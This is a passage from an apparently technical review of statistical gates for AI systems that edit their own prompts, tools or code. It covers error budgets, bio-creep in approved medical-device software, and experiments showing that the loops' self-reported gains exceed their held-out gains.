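Every faulty run under screening alone included a change that did harm. The error budget prevented this and raised the final score by 1.8 points, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. The ordinary 5% test did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations, so these results support testing on more data rather than using an error budget. At a stricter tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the other two methods.

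A second set of simulations shows how much the budget can limit improvement. The candidates were a mix of larger gains, small gains, useless changes and harmful ones. The score was an artificial total that started at zero and could grow without limit. The next table gives averages for two sizes of the larger gains.

| Larger gain | Policy | Runs with a false certification | Useful changes adopted per run | Final score |
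|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% test each time | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% test each time | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With the smaller gains, the budget eliminated about three-quarters of the improvement. The budget had little benefit, because almost all the errors it prevented would have been to adopt useless but harmless changes.

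The 5% test kept its error rate below 5% over the whole run partly because it was very cautious. The figures imply that a useless candidate that reached the test passed only about 1% of the time. Stricter levels also reduced power. For a gain of 0.10, power fell from 29% at the 5% level to under 5% at the level used for the tenth test. A better test would not have helped much, since no test at that level with 512 observations could have more than 14.6% power.

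In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates. They chose the copy that did best on development images and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954. The measured gain was 11.9 points, and the candidate passed at the 0.025 level, so it became the incumbent for the second round. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images. On the certification draws, however, only the candidate was right on 401 and only the incumbent on 405, so the incumbent stayed. On 12,804 further images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than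 the incumbent.

This run shows that the full procedure works in practice, but two tests are too few to measure an error rate. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

Wu and colleagues now treat several earlier results as exploratory. One is a run of 40 proposals on ImageNet-100 that adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. The bound for round 21 was below zero when they recalculated it under plausible assumptions. The original figures also labeled changes as accepted on CIFAR-10 (image classification) and LunarLander (a simulated control task), although the lower bounds shown were negative. A reported 5.5-point gain on CIFAR-100 used a different baseline, and the matched comparison gives 1.5 points.

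### Gradual deterioration in medical software

The problem of repeated updates arose in medical-device regulation before it arose with language-model agents. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update approved machine-learning software under a plan agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such a plan would need to prevent bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over a series of approved updates.

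Bio-creep can happen without any statistical error if the test allows a small loss. In a noninferiority test, a new version passes if it is worse than the incumbent by less than some margin. With a margin of 1 point, 20 updates could each pass and together lower the score by almost 20 points. A certificate that requires a positive gain over the incumbent avoids this problem.

Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software and tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Their approval policy allowed an update to be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from one proposal to the next. When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved version,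 both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it compared each proposal with every version approved so far, both stayed at about 78%.

Comparing proposals only with the original version is also unsafe. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. A policy that did this comparison approved more than 40 updates and ended at 75%, while the stricter policies approved about two and ended at 80%.

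The stricter policies also use error budgets, but over a moving window. One keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any recent window of 15 time points at or below 0.2. A test's error level becomes available again once the test leaves the window. With an infinite window, the policy would never recover the error level it had used, and its power would fade, a problem known as alpha-death. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic approval cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every few years, with an automatic policy in between.

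These guarantees assume that the patients stay similar over time. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, drops that assumption and proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. If the software can decline to make a prediction and incur a known loss instead, the policy keeps the average loss close to or below that level, as long as the population changes slowly enough.

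### Two frameworks for self-modifying agents

Sengupta's framework, SEA, keeps an agent's language model fixed but lets the agent modify its prompts, tools and limits. To test an edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain that remains valid at any stopping time. It then subtracts a correction for how the edit may change the data the agent encounters. Sengupta does not prove that this combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and data.

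The gate accepts an edit if the corrected bound is above −ε, for a chosen tolerance ε. Any tolerance above zero would allow bio-creep. Sengupta tested SEA on 52 software-repair problems, and in two comparisons the number solved rose from 24 to 28 and from 29 to 34. Sengupta left the gate out of those runs because it took too long, so the results are not evidence for the gate.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that learn from their failures but may lose abilities they already had. Its rule requires a large enough improvement on tasks that the incumbent fails and a small enough average change on tasks where it succeeds. Together, these two conditions guarantee a minimum overall gain. If the error levels of all the rounds add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total improvement is at least the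 sum of the guaranteed gains.

The rule counts every allowed change on the successful tasks as a possible loss, which creates a performance ceiling. Suppose the incumbent fails 4% of tasks and the allowed average change on the other 96% is 5 points. The rule requires the failed tasks to add more than 4.8 points to the overall score, but they can add at most 4, so it would reject even a candidate that fixes every failure and breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues remove this ceiling with another rule that uses the candidate's measured losses. They also prove that, for some candidates, as the gap to a perfect score shrinks, the number of runs needed to confirm an improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to that gap.

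In a test on data-science coding problems, Cai and colleagues used three methods to generate 288 changes to an agent. On separate audit tasks, 26 to 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target for improvement, depending on the method. Only two passed validation on 48 tasks. Repeated runs later supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks for one rejected change. The agent was producing useful changes, but the tests were too small to certify them.

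### Why an endless run may stop certifying

A lifetime error budget can eventually stop a loop from certifying anything. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests whose evidence has a fixed limit. Suppose there is a number C such that no possible sample is more than C times as probable under the candidate's actual gain as it would be with no gain. The test passes with probability at most αₖ when there is no gain. Adding up the probabilities of all the samples that would pass gives

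P(Aₖ | Gₖ) ≤ C × αₖ.

The expected number of certificates over all tests is at most C × (α₁ + α₂ + …), which is at most Cδ. Because this bound is finite, with probability 1 the loop certifies only finitely many changes, however many good ones it proposes.

The bound is little help in predicting when this happens, because C can be very large. If each of 512 observations is +1 or −1, C can be as large as 2⁵¹². In the running example, with levels of 0.05/[k(k+1)] and 400 tasks per test, an endless series of candidates worth 5 points each would receive only about 25 certificates in total.

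*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe. The evidence need not have a strict limit, but the error levels must fall at least as fast as 1/k^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens also calculates the most that any division of the budget could achieve. In one example with a million tests and a total budget of 1, a gate would accept at most about 87 changes on average, even if all of them were safe.

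Larger samples are the simplest way around the limit. In the earlier table, detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power takes 500 tasks at the first test and 1,770 at the hundredth. Each further tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 660 tasks per test. Shrinking gains are a bigger problem, because a score with a maximum cannot keep rising by the same amount. Each time the gain halves, the test needs four times as many tasks.

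Levels that fall more slowly, such as Sengupta's, can also avoid the limit in theory if the evidence from one test has no upper bound, as with normally distributed measurements. Returning the levels of successful tests to the budget slows the decline in power, but failed tests still use up the budget.

A formal proof uses none of the budget because it cannot certify a false claim. Scrivens demonstrates a gate that accepts a change to GPT-2, a small language model, only if the change stays within a distance calculated to be safe. The gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that the estimated constants behind the calculation were correct. The proof covers only safety, so an accepted change may not improve the model.

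*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that, even with proofs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject every other change if programs can run without limit and proposals can refer to the gate itself. Such a gate is possible with time limits and a finite number of proposals, but it can only identify improvements in the score it measures within those limits.

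A team can also settle for a weaker guarantee, such as one that covers only a moving window or a single year. If it restarts a 5% error budget each year, the guarantee holds for each year separately, but the chance of at least one false certification in ten years can reach 40%.

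## Measurements from language models that edit their own instructions

A simulation can fix the true gains in advance, but a working loop requires estimating them. Hu and Tang estimated them by scoring prompts on 600 held-out tasks that the loop never used. In most of their experiments, a Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own instruction. In each generation, the model read the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed set of selection tasks and adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance.

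The tasks came from three benchmarks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types; in Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types; and in GSM8K, it solves school mathematics problems. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." The held-out gains are still estimates, because a comparison of two instructions on the 600 held-out tasks has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

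### Most later rewrites did harm

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out tasks. On TREC, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the starting instruction. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger or newer models did little better.

Scores from a small selection set are unreliable for such candidates. With 16 tasks, the highest-scoring rewrite's real lead over its group's average was only 1 to 51% of its measured lead. Hu and Tang's noise model, described earlier, predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points, or 3 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of gains.

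They also compared the model's predictions with ordinary runs, using a separate pilot to estimate the distribution of true gains. The table shows the measured gain of an adopted change minus its held-out gain, in points.

| Selection tasks | First generation, observed | First generation, predicted | Changes to an already revised instruction, observed | Changes to an already revised instruction, predicted |
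|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The first-generation predictions match the observations closely only on average. With 16 tasks, the prediction was 7.0 points on Banking77, against 12.9 observed, and 5.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, against 1.9 observed. Each of these figures comes from only four to six adoptions.

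The later predictions are too high, probably because they assume fresh tasks while the loop reused the same ones. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score on those tasks, so the next candidate must beat a score that the incumbent could not repeat on fresh ones. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and it can make greedy acceptance more cautious than it looks.

One small experiment, with three runs per condition, used new selection tasks in every generation. The loop adopted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. New tasks make a significance test valid, but this loop used no such test, and most of its candidates were harmful.

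### Reported and real progress

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses and an analysis plan written in advance. It had eight runs per condition in each of four combinations of model and task. The first two columns of results show how far, under greedy acceptance, the final instruction's score on the selection tasks exceeded its held-out accuracy. The last two show the real gain over the starting instruction.

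| Model and task | Excess, 16 tasks (points) | Excess, 256 tasks (points) | Real gain, 16 tasks (points) | Real gain, 256 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and was just short of significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

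The other hypotheses had less support. Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC, as predicted, but there was no detectable improvement on GSM8K. In earlier experiments with three runs, the Banking77 loops with 16 tasks had ended 5.4 points below their starting accuracy. Hu and Tang predicted another loss, but the eight new runs ended only 0.6 points lower on average, within the noise. Scores on the selection tasks rose by 12.5 points in these runs.

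A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. With 16 selection tasks, the measured gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These results are exploratory because Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing the first four. Still, a team improving a prompt already in use is closer to this situation than to the one-sentence start.

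### Stricter rules for adopting changes

The planned study also compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was the exact paired test at the 5% level, with no correction for choosing the best of four. The second, select-then-confirm, chose a candidate on half the selection tasks and adopted it if it also scored higher than the incumbent on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that used a pilot to estimate each candidate's expected gain and adopted the best one if both its expected and measured gains were positive. The table gives held-out gains with 16 selection tasks.

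| Model and task | Greedy (points) | Exact test (points) | Select-then-confirm (points) | Bayesian rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

The Bayesian rule and select-then-confirm ended an average of 2.1 and 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, although Hu and Tang had predicted that both would beat it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The Bayesian rule did worst on GSM8K, where its pilot was a single run.

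On TREC, the loop missed most of the available gain because the exact test had too little power, though the test did prevent harmful adoptions. With 16 tasks, a candidate needs at least five more wins than losses to pass, a measured gain of 31 points. Only three candidates passed in 32 runs. None of them was harmful on the held-out tasks, whereas 19 of the 69 changes that greedy acceptance adopted were.

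With 64 tasks, the exact test led to 28 adopted changes, five of which were harmful. The test's 5% level did not account for choosing among four candidates or reusing the tasks.

Hu and Tang found that stricter rules did better when single decisions were examined on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision under the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28 points. This advantage may have disappeared over whole runs because lock-in already made greedy acceptance more cautious.

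### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions, then uses their validation scores to decide which to try next. Both optimized prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger model wrote the candidates. Each result averages five runs, and the GEPA results are for a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 tasks (points) | Held-out gain, 16 tasks (points) | Validation gain, 256 tasks (points) | Held-out gain, 256 tasks (points) |
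|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger validation set made GEPA's reported gain more accurate but did not improve the prompt. A small set leaves more of the budget for search, so GEPA attempted about ten times as many revisions with 16 tasks as with 256. MIPROv2 had nearly the same candidates in both conditions, so the larger set mainly helped it choose among them, and its held-out gain on TREC doubled. These figures concern only validation scores, whereas GEPA's published results come from separate test sets.

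Even with 100 validation tasks, a measured gain may not be real. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA found a prompt for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, that raised the score by 1.3 points on 100 validation tasks but lowered it by 0.8 points on the test set. The best of nine prompts with no real effect would typically appear to raise the validation score by 2.6 points, so the 1.3-point gain was weak evidence that the prompt helped.

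### An audit with 64 new tasks

To measure progress more accurately, Hu and Tang suggest scoring the starting instruction and the current one on tasks that played no part in selection. With 64 such tasks, this audit takes 128 answers, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score its candidates. Across 151 runs, the loop's own estimate of its gain was 10.8 points too high on average. The audit removed that bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

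An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. The standard error formula gives about the same error for 64 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.45 per task. Doubling the audit to 128 tasks reduced the error to 4.4 points. With the same standard deviation, certifying a 5-point gain with 80% power would take about 500 tasks.

### The betting test in PACE

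*PACE* reports much better results for a strict rule. The rule applies a betting test to each proposed prompt edit, staking half the bankroll on every task where the candidate and the incumbent disagree. The loop adopts the edit if the bankroll reaches 20 times its starting value within 40 tasks, which are the same in every round. An adoption counts as false if the edit did not raise accuracy in a separate audit on 120 tasks.

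The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K. In the first setting, which had five runs per model, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and the loop could make a large improvement by removing it. In the second, which had three runs per model, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly.

| Setting and model | Greedy, adoptions per run | Greedy, share false | Greedy, change in accuracy (points) | Betting test, adoptions per run | Betting test, change in accuracy (points) |
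|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Planted improvement, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large improvement, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large improvement, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No large improvement, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first setting, the betting test adopted the planted improvement in every run and nothing else. In the second, it adopted two changes across nine runs, and the reported rates imply that the audit counted both as false. The results show more clearly that greedy acceptance makes needless changes than that those changes do damage. With the 3B model, every change greedy acceptance adopted was false, but accuracy did not fall, so these edits were mostly useless rather than harmful. Its 20-point shortfall with the same model in the first setting is within the variation between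 runs.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did as well as the betting test in the first setting, so the benefit there came from requiring strong evidence. Stopping early did save answers, with the betting test using about 18% fewer than greedy acceptance.

The test's 5% limit on false adoptions covers only one fixed candidate on fresh tasks. *PACE* does not claim a bound for the whole run and treats the effect of reusing the 40 tasks as an empirical question. In its published algorithm, the generator receives only the current prompt, so the candidates do not depend on the 40 tasks until the first adoption. After that, the current prompt is one that did well on those tasks, and every later candidate builds on it. The proof no longer applies, because earlier results on the same tasks have influenced which prompts are compared.

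A 5% limit on each decision does not justify skipping a correction across rounds, as *PACE* argues it does, because many tests at 5% can still produce a false certification. A better explanation for the good results is that the test is far stricter than 5% on such a small sample. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so even a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. If the two versions disagree on 16% of tasks, as in the running example, a useless change passes about 0.1% of the time on 40 tasks. The same strictness lets a change with a real gain of 5 points pass only about 1% of the time.

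### Why the two studies differ

The planted improvement added 57 points or more, so even a strict test was very unlikely to miss it. Hu and Tang's loops had to find smaller gains, often over several steps. On their 16-task sets, the betting test would require a measured gain of at least 50 points. They tried a version with an adaptive stake in three exploratory runs on TREC with the 1.5B model. With 16 tasks, it adopted nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 tasks, it gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. *PACE* shows some of the same tradeoff. When the planted improvement added only about 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and the betting test gained 14, though 17% of greedy acceptance's adoptions were false.

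Greedy acceptance also adopted 13 to 21 changes per run in the second *PACE* setting, but only about two in Hu and Tang's planned study with 16 tasks. Random variation in the answers probably explains much of this difference. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per task and kept the result, so an incumbent with a lucky score stayed hard to beat. If a loop rescores the incumbent each round, the incumbent loses that advantage and another candidate can win by chance. The higher adoption rate in Hu and Tang's experiment with new selection tasks fits this explanation.

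The evidence that greedy acceptance lowers accuracy comes from very few runs. In *PACE*, the 0.5B model lost 4.9 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in three runs on Banking77, but it did not recur in eight new runs.

In these studies, a strict test prevented most bad changes from being adopted. Whether the final system was also better varied between studies, depending on how many good changes the test rejected. In either case, the loop's own score is not a reliable measure of accuracy. In Hu and Tang's planned study, select-then-confirm with 16 tasks still ended with selection scores 10 to 18 points above held-out accuracy.

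### Other audits of self-improvement

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that a stricter acceptance rule improved whole runs. They added an exact paired test to SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions for an agent, and gave extra weight to tasks that an edit breaks. Across five benchmarks and four models, the final score was higher than with greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

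This is the strongest evidence against generalizing from Hu and Tang's result, but it has gaps. The results table has no intervals and no scores for the unedited starting documents, so it is unclear whether the stricter rule found better edits or only avoided bad ones. Wang, Xia and colleagues also tuned the stricter rule's settings on held-out data, while greedy acceptance had no settings to tune. They acknowledge that they reused the validation tasks and did not control the error rate over a whole run.

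*ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates how much a simple safeguard reduces the adoption of both useless and useful edits in a loop with very little validation data. When an edit affects two validation episodes, greedy acceptance adopts it if more episodes improve than worsen, while the safeguard requires both to improve. For a useless edit with a 10% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of worsening it, the safeguard lowers the chance of adoption from 17% to 1%. For a useful edit with a 50% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of worsening it, the safeguard also lowers the chance of adoption, from 65% to 25%.

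A loop that requires better scores on held-out tasks can still adopt changes that don't help if it keeps using those tasks to accept small gains. In one run described in *Regimes* (2026), a loop with such a rule adopted five changes. The middle ones were real improvements, but the last two were no better than chance and left the final gain at only 1 point.

Other audits examine whole methods of self-improvement. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained copy of a model through the same evaluation as the trained versions. The untrained copy appeared to learn 7 of 25 competition problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. They then pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model and applied an exact test to each problem. By this test, training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 8 to 11 of 22 rarely solved problems, while three forms of self-training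 improved it on at most two.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic changes to the software around coding agents. On 34 held-out tasks, the average gain across three models was zero. That sample is too small to rule out a useful gain. If the standard deviation were 0.4 per task, each model's result would have a standard error of about 7 points. Letting an agent revise its tools and memory for each of a series of unfamiliar games raised the average score from 43 to 78 with one model and from 21 to 38 with another. Because these gains came from adapting to each game, they do not show that a revised version would do better on new ones.

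When agents learn from a stream of tasks, the result can depend on the order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments with agents that write notes for later use. On a web-browsing benchmark, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 points in the usual order, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but lowered it by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The usual order starts with easier tasks, so a claim about the learning procedure needs several runs in different orders.

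Gains can also fail to carry over for reasons other than selection noise. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learned only from failed attempts. The agents often solved the same tasks on a second try but rarely improved on new ones. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, held-out scores were no better than without any lessons in four of five cases. Learning from successful attempts helped more.

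*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that prompts chosen on a small validation sample beat the starting prompt by a median of 2.4 points on unseen tasks. But the candidates' scores on the sample only weakly predicted their order on the unseen tasks, with a median rank correlation of 0.20.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) fixed its held-out tasks, random seeds and main test in advance. With 48 new seeds per task, the edited agent completed 45.2% of attempts and the unedited one 41.6%. About half the tasks took place in rooms that also appear in the training data, so the result is weaker evidence of improvement in unfamiliar surroundings.
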